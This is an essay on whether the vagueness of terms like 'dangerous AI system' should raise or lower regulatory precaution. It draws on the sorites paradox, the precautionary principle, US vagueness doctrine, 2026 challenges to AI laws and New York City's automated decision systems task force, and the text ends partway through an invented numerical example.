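# Should Vagueness in Defining a Dangerous Technology Change How Much Precaution It Warrants?

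## Vagueness, uncertainty and precaution

Laws on hazardous technology often depend on words without sharp boundaries, such as "dangerous", "dual-use" (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends) and "superintelligent". Philosophers call such words vague because some cases clearly fall under them, some clearly fall outside them, and others are borderline. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before scientists have established it. It entered German environmental law in the 1970s, and scholars now also discuss it for artificial intelligence (AI). Both subjects arise when a regulator has to decide how much precaution to take against a technology that nobody can define sharply.

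Suppose a statute lets a regulator stop the release of any "dangerous AI system", and a developer submits a new model for review. Ten outside specialists test it. The model breaks into a simulated company network in four attempts out of ten, but fails every time against a network with good defences. All ten specialists accept these results and roughly agree on how much damage the model's users would do with it in a year. Six of them call the model dangerous and four do not, and nobody can name a further test that would settle the question.

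### Borderline cases and the sorites series

The specialists are stuck on a borderline case, one that stays undecided even when everybody knows all the relevant facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has such cases. Baldness is the usual example. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) described Picasso as clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as clearly not, and pointed out that nothing in the way people use the word sets an exact number of hairs as the cutoff.

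The sorites puzzle, named after the Greek word for "heap", shows how such cases arise. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either. Historians usually credit the puzzle to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions that must hold for a word to give rise to the puzzle. The cases must form a series ordered along whatever dimension decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other.

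The word "dangerous" is vague. Suppose, for simplicity, that danger depended only on how often a model breaks into a test network, and that 1,001 models were lined up from one that never succeeds to one that always does, each succeeding a tenth of a percentage point more often than the one before. The first model is not dangerous and the last one is. A tenth of a point seems too small to make a safe model dangerous, but anyone who accepts this at every step has to conclude that the last model is safe too. The same reasoning in reverse implies that the first model is dangerous, even though it never succeeds.

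Most theorists think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where. The mistake is easy to make in regulation. A developer can always point out that its new model is barely stronger than one already on the market, and a campaigner can always point out that a permitted model is barely weaker than a banned one. Philosophers call it a "forced march" when a speaker must classify every item in the series in turn. A regulator who reviews one release after another is in this position. Each approval can look reasonable compared with the previous one, even if the series ends with the approval of a plainly dangerous model.

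There are still clear cases, however. The model that always breaks in is dangerous whether or not anyone can find the point where danger starts. Philosophers disagree about the middle of the series. Some hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, while most trace the vagueness to the word's meaning. Further testing of the models would not reveal the boundary on either view.

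Many cases that look borderline turn out not to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes absolute borderline cases from the far more common ones that a particular method can't settle but another could. For example, a model with a middling score on a short questionnaire may be impossible to classify from that score alone but easy to classify after a week of hands-on testing. The regulator should clearly order the testing in such a case.

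### Problems that resemble vagueness

The questionnaire example is a case of empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the facts rather than about what words mean. If nobody has checked whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, the doubt is about what the model can do. An experiment could in principle resolve that doubt, and the result would help even a regulator who had never considered what "dangerous" means.

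A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Some people call an AI model "open" when its developer has published its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour), and others only when the licence also lets anyone modify and reuse it. Two officials arguing about whether a model is open may find that they are using the word differently, and the argument ends once they agree on a meaning. Choosing a meaning does not remove vagueness in the same way. If an official explains that by "dangerous" she means "able to cause serious damage", it is still unclear how much damage counts as serious.

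A general term covers many different things, but its boundary can still be clear. "Model with more than a billion parameters" (a model's parameters are its adjustable numbers) covers chatbots, translation programs and tools for predicting the shapes of proteins, but one can still tell whether a given model belongs by counting its parameters. People who complain that a law is "vague" sometimes mean only that it covers a lot.

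Disagreement over values is harder to separate from vagueness. Two experts may agree on how much cheaper a model will make fraud and how much easier it will make getting medical advice, yet differ over whether the trade-off is worth it. The six specialists who call the invented model dangerous may mind the damage more than the other four do. One way to find out is to ask all ten what the regulator should do with the model, without using "dangerous" or any synonym. If they now agree, they differed only over the word. If they split six to four again, they disagree about how much harm to tolerate, and a better definition will not help.

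In real disputes about AI, these problems usually occur together, and the facts are rarely as settled as in the invented case. The distinctions matter because the other problems each have their own remedy. Tests can supply missing facts, a stipulation can settle a double meaning, a narrower term can replace one that is too broad, and a political decision can settle a conflict of values. It is much less clear what the remedy for vagueness is, or whether vagueness needs one.

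### What two official texts require

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious harm. Its best-known form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where "serious or irreversible damage" threatens the environment, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This only rules out one excuse for waiting. It does not oblige anyone to act or specify how sure one has to be that a threat exists.

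The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) contains a much fuller procedure. Officials may invoke the principle when someone has identified potentially negative effects of a product, process or phenomenon, and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. They may then impose a ban, fund research, warn the public, or decide to do nothing. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk eminently political.

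Whatever measure officials choose has to be proportionate, meaning that its burden must fit the size and likelihood of the harm it guards against. The European Commission defined proportionality slightly differently, asking that measures fit the level of protection a society has chosen, and made comparing costs and benefits a separate step. Together, the two steps rule out pursuing zero risk and push officials towards milder measures, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, wherever these protect people equally well. A total ban may still be the only possible response in some cases, though it may be disproportionate in others.

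Principle 15 and the Communication both deal with gaps in scientific knowledge, but neither Principle 15 nor the Communication's guidelines for applying the precautionary principle cover cases where the category itself is unclear. The European Commission did list the usual sources of scientific uncertainty: researchers' choice of variable, measurements, samples, models and assumed causal relationship, along with missing data and controversy over existing data. The choice of variable comes closest to the problem of the ten specialists, since what testers measure depends on what they take danger to be. But the Commission lists it as a feature of scientific method and gives no guidance for cases where people agree on every measurement and still cannot agree on whether to call a technology dangerous.

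Scholars who apply the principle to AI do not necessarily close this gap. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, which deals with human genomics and AI, expands Rio's wording to "lack of full scientific [and technological] certainty". The addition covers more kinds of factual doubt, but it does not help a regulator who has all the facts and no agreed category.

A footnote in the European Commission's Communication could mislead such a regulator. It quotes the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which observed in a dispute over growth hormones that divergent views among qualified scientists may indicate scientific uncertainty. The ten specialists agree on every finding, and even on the likely damage, although their six-to-four split resembles such uncertainty. Their shared estimate of the damage is still only an estimate, and to that extent the precautionary principle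 applies in the ordinary way, so the regulator should not wait for proof. If the regulator also treated the split as missing knowledge, the guidelines would call for more research and a review of the measure in the light of new data. New data might show that the model is much stronger or weaker than everyone believed, so that it is no longer a borderline case. If the data only confirmed the present results, the split would remain, and the regulator would have no new reason to end a precaution based on the split alone.

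### The category, the harm and the principle

A precautionary rule can be vague in several ways, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. The hazard category may be vague, as "dangerous AI system" is. The harm may also be vague. A law could name one particular model, leaving no doubt about what it covered, and still require the developer to act on "serious damage" without making clear whether a thousand small thefts would qualify. The precautionary principle itself may be vague about how much precaution to take, or who should pay for it.

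Turner and Hartzell (2004) usefully discuss the vagueness of harm in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. They noted that large-scale spraying of pesticides can indisputably harm the environment, but asked whether the same is true of a person putting a little weed killer on a kitchen garden. They treated this example together with forest fires, which people long believed were always harmful until ecologists found otherwise. The fires are a case of empirical uncertainty, since people were wrong about what fires do. The garden example need not involve empirical uncertainty, because someone could know what happened to every drop of weed killer and every insect in the soil and still hesitate over whether to say that the gardener had harmed the environment.

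Most of the published argument, though, concerns the vagueness of the precautionary principle itself. Turner and Hartzell examined the version that advocates of the principle produced at the 1998 Wingspread Conference, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment". They tried to sharpen it step by step, but each repair led to a new difficulty. If the duty falls on whoever contributes to the activity, it is unclear whether a shopper who buys unlabelled genetically modified food is a contributor. If the principle requires the most effective measures, nobody can identify them without knowing the causes, yet the principle was invoked because the causes were unknown. Limiting the duty to cost-effective measures would avoid endless precaution, but it would bring back the calculation of costs and benefits that the principle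 was supposed to do without. They concluded that the principle is plausible only because it is vague, and that it can unite people with shared commitments but cannot guide decisions.

Marchant and Mossman (2005) went further in *Arbitrary and Capricious*, a study, supported by the American Enterprise Institute, of European court decisions. They argued that the precautionary principle "by its very nature" cannot become more precise. They conceded that other criteria for handling risk, such as cost-benefit analysis, are also unclear in places, but said people have refined those over time. In their view, supporters have reason to leave the principle unspecified, because a mild version would add nothing to existing practice and no government could tolerate a strict one. Their examples of arbitrary use include Norway invoking the principle against cornflakes with added vitamins and the European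 Union invoking it to justify state aid to coal producers. They picked these examples to make a case, and the cornflakes example seems to show officials acting on thin evidence more than officials confused by the principle's wording. Still, they have a serious reason for concern. As Marchant (2003) had already argued in *From general policy to legal rule*, the ambiguity would matter less if the principle were only an aspiration, but every jurisdiction that adopted it soon made it a binding legal rule.

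The principle's defenders concede much of this. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) admitted that the lack of a clear definition is a problem, and they thought it a weak defence to reply that other decision rules are just as unclear. Older rules at least have court cases and official guidance to fill the gaps. Sandin and colleagues argued that people can fill the gaps in the precautionary principle too, by specifying which hazards it covers, how much evidence triggers it, what measures it calls for, and whether those measures are mandatory or merely permitted. They set Rio's wording aside as "argumentative" because it limits the arguments people may use and does not direct anyone to act.

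Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms*, replied to Turner and Hartzell. He agreed that the principle is vague in several ways but denied that this was a reason to abandon it. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he described a legal principle as a reason that counts in one direction and that other reasons may outweigh. Rejecting every principle that needs interpretation would mean giving up most other principles too, including sustainable development. In a passage that appears in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, the legal scholar Fisher likewise distinguished principles from rules such as a speed limit, which a driver breaks by going above 60 kilometres an hour.

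The defenders seem right that vagueness alone does not disqualify the principle. They are less convincing on whether a court can apply it predictably, which was Marchant's worry. Part of the trouble may be ambiguity rather than vagueness. According to *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle*, people have read the principle both as maximin (choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad) and as minimax regret (choose the option that can fall least far short of what would have been best), and these rules can lead to conflicting choices in the same case. One can deal with this ambiguity by choosing between the rules.

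How clear the principle is and how an unclear hazard category affects the precaution a technology warrants are separate questions, so none of this decides the case of the ten specialists. Suppose a legislature made the principle perfectly precise by requiring the regulator to stop any dangerous AI system whose expected damage exceeds a stated sum. The specialists would still disagree over whether the model is a dangerous AI system. Conversely, a very vague principle could apply to a single named chemical whose identity nobody doubts.

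Vagueness about the category "dangerous" might lower the precaution warranted, because officials who cannot say what they are restricting may stop harmless models and leave developers unable to tell whether they comply. It might instead raise the precaution warranted, because some dangerous models could fall outside any line the regulator draws, which would be a reason to draw the line further out. Or it might make no difference, because the specialists already agree on what the model can do and how much damage to expect, and the regulator would learn nothing more about the harm by settling whether to call the model "dangerous".

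## The argument that a danger must be defined before it is restricted

If vagueness lowers the precaution a technology warrants, the likeliest reason is that a state ought to define a danger before restricting it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People must be able to know what the law forbids.
2. A restriction on an ill-defined class of things stops harmless activity, and deters still more of it because cautious people keep well away from a line they cannot see.
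3. Nobody can collect evidence that a class of things is dangerous without being able to tell which things belong to it.
4. Therefore, until someone has defined the technology, the state should not restrict it.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. Someone could accept them all and still want the state to restrict the cases everybody recognises, or to choose a milder measure than a ban. The argument works only if a restriction has to cover the whole class at once and penalise anyone who misjudges what belongs to it.

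### Who makes the argument about AI

Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, wrote in a post for Apolitical, an online network for public servants, that laws "need a clearly defined scope that everyone can understand." The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and he thought the debate over the Act's definition of AI was probably unresolvable. He argued that researchers coined "artificial intelligence" in 1956 to name a field of study, like "physics" or "biology", and that people later mistook it for the name of a kind of object. Definitions of this object, he said, borrow words such as "learning" and "reasoning" from human psychology, or list long-established mathematical methods. He concluded that AI is "not a useful term for precise communication or as the basis for legislation".

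Waller still wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful acts in areas such as policing and medical diagnosis, whatever technology people use to commit them. (Jonas Schuett's proposal to define regulated systems by their risks is similar.) Waller's approach avoids the word "AI", but "harm" has borderline cases too, as the example of the gardener with the weed killer showed. Waller also said that anyone should be able to easily tell whether a law covers a case, and a law against harmful acts would often fail that test too.

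An essay in the magazine Persuasion is closer to the premise about evidence. It responds to the campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. The essay describes intelligence as "a subjective judgment more like 'beauty' or 'virtue'", made up of many competencies that may not be quantifiable, and calls comparisons between machines and people "a fool's errand". If that is right, nobody could establish that a system had become superintelligent, let alone that such systems are dangerous as a class. Yet the essay also says it should be a priority to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" AI systems, although "more powerful" is no more precise than "superintelligent". The real disagreement with Miotti seems to be about facts, since the essay also denies that AI systems will improve themselves without limit or adopt goals of their own.

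The argument's most direct use is in court. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked federal judges to block two state laws, arguing in part that their key terms were undefined.

### Fair notice in American law

US courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please.

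In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Contractors who paid less risked a fine or jail for each day they did so. But employers in the same area paid different wages for the same work, so there was no single current rate, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Court ruled that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

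The Court was more lenient in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A record shop that sold pipes and rolling papers complained that it could not tell which of its goods counted. The Court upheld the ordinance and said that how precise a law must be depends on the kind of law. Economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can be expected to read the rules before they act and can often ask officials what they mean. Civil penalties require less precision than criminal ones because a wrong guess has less severe consequences. A requirement that the offender acted knowingly can also make up for some vagueness. A law that might inhibit free speech has to be clearer.

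The third case, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), was about a definition based on risk. Federal law raised the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from at most ten years in prison to at least fifteen if the offender had three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or "violent" felonies. Violent felonies included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine how that type of crime was ordinarily committed, estimate the risk, and decide whether it was serious enough, without considering what the offender had actually done. The Supreme Court declared the clause void after trying to apply it in four earlier cases.

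The Court gave two reasons, which correspond roughly to empirical uncertainty and vagueness. Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of an imagined crime, and they did not know how much risk the clause required. The two problems together made the clause intolerable. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Many criminal laws do this, and their thresholds are just as vague.

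A law allowing a regulator to stop the release of a "dangerous AI system" looks fairly safe by these tests. The regulator would be judging an actual model on its test results, the people bound by the law would be companies with lawyers, and a developer would learn the decision before it faced any penalty. The law would have to be clear about which developers must submit their models, but it could be less clear about which models will pass. A law that sent people to prison for having built a dangerous system would be much harder to defend. A criminal ban such as the US superintelligence bill, with its 20-year penalties, would face the stricter test.

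### Challenges to AI laws in 2025 and 2026

So far, courts seem to treat AI laws in much the same way. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within weeks xAI asked a federal court to suspend it. The company argued that the law forced it to give away trade secrets and was too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

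Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March. xAI had objected that the statute does not define "dataset", but he answered that the company "seems to understand and use with ease" the word throughout its own complaint, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. He also found that the law makes "high-level summary" clear enough by listing what the summary must contain, as AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* explains. The list, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), has twelve topics, including who owns the data and how many data points there are, for which the law accepts "general ranges". So the legislature did not define its terms precisely, but it gave developers enough detail to work with.

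The refusal was only preliminary, and the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that when the appeal reached the Ninth Circuit in November, the panel appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

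xAI also sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. It called the terms "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care" too vague, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another firm, Baker Botts, noted a further complaint, that the legislature had left key terms for the state's attorney general to settle later by rulemaking. No judge had ruled on any of this when enforcement stopped. As Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported, a magistrate judge paused the law in April after xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general filed a joint motion. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would renew its challenge within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a replacement law. The episode doesn't show that the terms were too vague, though it does show that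 a complaint of vagueness can help delay a law before anyone decides whether it is sound.

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" about candidates during election season, and violators could face criminal charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident sued in June 2025, and a federal judge struck the law down in January 2026. The main problem was a clause covering anyone who recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. Speakers therefore had to assess the political risk of a joke for themselves, and the judge objected that enforcement would depend on "the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency". The state did not appeal, and it paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to Alliance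 Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

The disclosure duty on companies survived and the criminal law on political speech did not, which fits the pattern of *Hoffman Estates*, although two decisions by trial judges are not much evidence. Hawaii would have lost even with a clearer law, because the judge also found that the state could have used less restrictive means, such as public education. Free-speech objections alone can invalidate a deepfake law. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's law.

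### Open texture, rules and standards

Waller's ideal of a law whose scope is clear in every case is probably unattainable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard explanation in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". He thought lawmakers could not remove it, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and do not decide what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up. A council that wrote the rule to keep the park quiet may never have considered whether children's electric cars are worth the noise.

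Lon Fuller objected, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule forbids it. This makes the define-first argument weaker still, because even a perfect definition of "vehicle" would not settle whether the memorial is allowed. The park keeper can still turn away lorries without first deciding whether roller skates are vehicles.

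Lawmakers can choose how much to settle in advance. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, has a trigger (the condition that brings a restriction into force) that an official can check without judgement. Applying a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", requires judgement about whether the trigger has been met. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as one of timing, since lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act and judges work out the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to obey and apply because people pay for legal advice and courts decide the same question repeatedly.

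In a simple model, a precise rule is the cheaper choice once its total savings across later cases exceed the extra cost of writing it. If the rule costs an extra $2 million to write and saves $20,000 per case, it pays for itself after 100 cases. A common, repetitive activity such as driving justifies precise rules, but a new technology that a few companies are developing in different ways may not, at least at first.

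Kaplow also rejected the common view that rules are bound to be over-inclusive (catching cases that don't carry the risk) or under-inclusive (missing cases that do). He argued that people get this impression by comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, when a rule can have as many exceptions as its drafters are willing to write. His framework needs adjusting for severe hazards, however, because courts that decide what a standard requires only after the event may do so too late to prevent irreversible damage. A regulator can avoid this by applying the standard before release, as in the ten specialists' model.

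Timothy Endicott argued in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) and *The Value of Vagueness* (2005) that vagueness can be useful in a law, because a precise line may treat people arbitrarily. English law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect a child in a manner likely to cause unnecessary suffering, but does not say how many minutes a parent may leave a child of a given age alone. If it set a limit, courts would have to convict some careful parents and acquit some neglectful ones. Endicott concluded that vague laws are compatible with the rule of law and sometimes serve it better than precise ones.

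Roy Sorensen (2001) disagreed in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law*. He argued that a common defense of vague laws, that they leave hard questions to later officials who will know more, only works for cases that further inquiry could settle. In an absolute borderline case, the later official can't find the answer either, and a judge who has to give a verdict ends up asserting something nobody can know. In his view, people who praise vagueness are really praising something else, such as the generality of a word that covers many kinds of case.

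The two positions are largely compatible. Sorensen denied that absolute borderline cases are useful, but one can agree with him and still think that a word such as "neglect" is useful despite them. Endicott's best point is that lawmakers often cannot have the useful word without the borderline cases. Those cases are then a drawback of regulating, to be weighed against the arbitrariness of a sharper line. Sorensen seems right that there is no benefit in the ten specialists being unable to decide. It doesn't follow that the statute would be better without the word "dangerous", and neither author's view implies that lawmakers must wait for a definition.

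### Whether over-breadth counts against precaution

The premise about harmless activity is partly true. One of the Hawaii plaintiffs told the court that she would hold back from posting because she feared prosecution. Judges accept such self-censorship as a real injury, but officials can easily overlook it because nobody records what people decide not to do.

But critics who call a law too broad are often asking for a better law against the same harm. xAI has also challenged Minnesota's law against "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), for example, accepted that people may reasonably dislike such apps but criticised the law for not being narrowly tailored.

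Some invented numbers show when the objection applies to restriction itself and not only to a law's wording. Suppose a law covers 200 AI systems, ten of which would cause serious damage. A tighter wording would cover 30 systems, including nine of the ten. The burden on the 170 systems it leaves out is a reason to choose the tighter wording, but a very weak reason against restricting the ten. Suppose instead that every wording that catches nine of the dangerous systems also catches about 190 harmless ones. Any restriction then brings that burden, which counts against restricting at all under the principle of proportionality. Even so, it counts more heavily against a ban than against a duty to report test results.

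Officials have to try different wordings to find out which situation they are in. They therefore have a reason to put effort into drafting, and perhaps to begin with a light measure, but they cannot conclude in advance that no acceptable wording exists.

Narrowing a definition can leave harmful technologies unregulated. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, discussed the algorithm that British regulators used to set school grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Students and parents protested, and senior civil servants resigned. The algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, so a law limited to complex modern AI would not have covered it. O'Shaughnessy therefore advised regulators to start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement becomes unworkable or where a harm is specific to complex systems. He also thought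 they could sometimes do without a definition, for instance by making people liable for the harm they cause.

### Acting on a hazard before classifying it

The premise about evidence conflicts with the history of medicine, where doctors regularly identify a danger before they can classify it. In March 2003 the World Health Organization issued a worldwide alert about a severe form of pneumonia, which it named SARS. Nobody knew its cause. Officials counted as a suspected case anyone who had a high fever and a cough or difficulty breathing, and who had recently been near another case or in an affected area. This description inevitably included people with other infections, but hospitals used it to isolate patients before laboratories confirmed in mid-April that a new coronavirus was responsible. The outbreak was over by July, after roughly 8,000 cases.

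In the response to AIDS, a crude category allowed officials to act early but also led them to treat some people unjustly. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published a working definition of the disease in September 1982. It was good enough for counting cases, and the CDC revised it several times as knowledge improved. In March 1983, before scientists had established which virus caused the disease, the US government asked members of high-risk groups not to give blood. Those groups included recent Haitian immigrants, whom the CDC removed from the list in 1985 after years of stigma.

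Both examples involve empirical uncertainty as well as an unsettled category, so they don't isolate the effect of vagueness. They do show that people can gather evidence with a rough description, as long as different observers mostly apply it to the same cases. The premise is right to that extent, since combining two hospitals' SARS figures would have been useless if they had meant completely different things by the term. Disputes over categories have caused years of delay with some chemicals and weapons.

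Investigators can also study a single object without classifying it. The ten specialists did not have to agree on what "dangerous" means before they could learn how often their model broke into a network. The Persuasion essay's point about intelligence is limited in the same way, because even if nobody can measure intelligence as a whole, somebody can test whether a particular system helps a novice design a virus.

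### The New York City task force

New York City is the best-known example of officials getting stuck on a definition in AI policy. In 2017 the city council considered a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of their automated decision systems, the software they use to help decide matters such as school places and benefits. The administration objected that publication would violate contracts with vendors. The council dropped the requirement and added a task force to study the subject (Greyerbiehl, 2019, *Automated Decision System Task Force*).

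The law defined an automated decision system for the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force as any computerised implementation of an algorithm that an agency used "to make or assist in making decisions". In its report, the task force (2019) explained that this definition was hard to work with because it arguably covered even adding up figures with a spreadsheet formula. Members disagreed about whether this breadth mattered. Some preferred a broad definition because a narrower one might leave out tools that deserved scrutiny. Others feared that a broad one would distract the city from the tools the council had in mind and make the recommendations impossible to carry out.

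The task force had 20 members, including its three chairs, and about 18 months to do its work. It considered alternative definitions "over many months" but never agreed on one. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, former member Albert Fox Cahn recalled the group asking whether written procedures such as the police department's Patrol Guide could count as automation, since they also replace an individual's discretion.

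Meanwhile, the city kept using the systems. A year into the task force's work, the Brooklyn Eagle reported that police were using them to anticipate crimes, social workers to assess the risk of child abuse, and courts to compute risk scores for decisions on sentencing and parole. These were clear cases of the technology, and a critical "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute (2019), a research group, named predictive policing and pretrial risk assessment among its examples. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reported that the institute had also published its own list of systems in use in the city. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), an advocacy group, pointed out that outside organisations had agreed on a definition among themselves by August 2018, three months after the mayor convened the task force.

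The episode gives the define-first argument some support, because uncertainty about the definition helped delay the evidence. A few members wanted to examine examples of the city's systems, but others resisted, partly because it was hard to say which tools met the definition. The group eventually reviewed four examples. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) complained that the final report gave New Yorkers "little information" on how agencies used the technology.

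The dispute over the definition was only one obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. Members also worried about privacy, security and companies' proprietary information, and they could not agree on whether a new city office should have the power to enforce anything. The council had abandoned the strongest measure, publication of source code, before the task force existed. Since like-minded outside groups settled on a definition quickly, the members' disagreement may have been partly about how much oversight agencies should accept, which better wording could not have resolved.

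The task force got out of the difficulty by leaving the statutory definition alone and recommending criteria for deciding which systems to examine first. These included whether a tool uses personal information, how easily someone can explain it, and how seriously and permanently it may affect a person's liberty or finances. A spreadsheet might still count as an automated decision system, but nobody would have to spend time on it. O'Shaughnessy wrote that the group's ambitions had shrunk to "simply defining the types of systems that should be subject to oversight". This is a little harsh, since the report also recommended a central office, a channel for public complaints, and a process for detecting discrimination. But the recommendations were general and only advisory, and the task force could have adopted its criteria a year earlier.

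### The amount of precaution and its form

The demand for fair notice is the most defensible of the three premises. It is strongest when the state punishes people after the event, and weaker when an official reviews a product in advance. It gives lawmakers a reason to prefer prior approval to prosecution, civil penalties to prison, and a list of clear cases to an undefined term. These are choices between forms of precaution, and lawmakers can make them without believing that the hazard is smaller.

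The burden on harmless activity can also affect how much precaution is warranted, but only when officials cannot find a wording that avoids most of it. The claim about evidence is false as it stands, because investigators can start with a crude description as long as different people apply it in roughly the same way.

The conclusion that the state should not restrict an undefined technology therefore doesn't follow. Vagueness could still leave people with less protection than the risk warrants in one situation. Suppose that only a criminal ban would work against some hazard, perhaps because anyone could create it in private and no inspector would see it in time, but that nobody can write the ban clearly enough for people to know when they are breaking it. A legal system that requires fair notice could not adopt the ban, and officials would have to use weaker measures even though the danger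 would be just as great.

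## The argument that an unclear boundary calls for a wider margin

Vagueness can also look like a reason for more precaution. A walker in fog who knows that there is a cliff somewhere ahead stops sooner than she would on a clear day. A regulator who cannot see where a dangerous class of technology begins should, on the same reasoning, stop developers earlier:

1. Entering the dangerous class would cause severe harm that is hard to undo.
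2. Nobody can say exactly where the class begins.
3. Stopping too early costs less than going too far.
4. Therefore, developers should stop well short of anything that might belong to the class.

Toxicologists set exposure limits for people by taking a level that experiments found acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. This margin allows for the possibility that people react more strongly than animals do. AI developers reason similarly when they apply safeguards to a new model if they can't rule out that it has reached a dangerous level of ability. But the toxicologists' doubt is about a fact, how the human body responds to a chemical. A margin is less obviously sensible when the doubt is about where a word applies.

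### When a margin is worth its cost

The premise about what people give up for caution does not hold for every technology, so the argument must explain when caution is worth the sacrifice. One possible rule is maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. On its own, this rule is too cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid a worst outcome only one point lower.

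The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, therefore restricted maximin to cases that meet four conditions. Decision-makers cannot estimate how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are very unreliable. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes. The threats are realistic. Gardiner gave buying insurance as an everyday example, and he thought the dispute over climate precautions was really about whether the conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable.

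*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule can capture precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as better models. That may be right, but Gardiner's conditions are still a useful check on the wider-margin argument. The argument assumes an unacceptable and presumably realistic outcome, but it leaves out the condition about how much people want what lies beyond the stopping point. People may hardly miss a solvent that has a cheap substitute, but they would mind much more about going without a technology that might cure diseases.

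Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives a more flexible account, which starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. To apply this requirement, officials have to specify a harm, the evidence of that harm they need before acting, and the precaution to take. They first choose a safety target and define the harm as any failure to meet it. They then choose the weakest evidence requirement that does not lead them to recommend both for and against the same precaution. If several precautions qualify, they take the least costly.

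The requirement to take the least costly precaution limits how wide the margin can be. Steel's account allows a margin wide enough to meet the safety target, but an official who wants a wider one has to show that the narrower one would miss the target.

### An example with a hidden boundary

In an invented example, a developer can build a model at any capability level from 0 to 9, and each level is worth 100 to society whatever else happens. A sharp boundary lies somewhere between levels 4 and 7, with every point in that range equally likely, and crossing it causes a one-time loss of 1,000.

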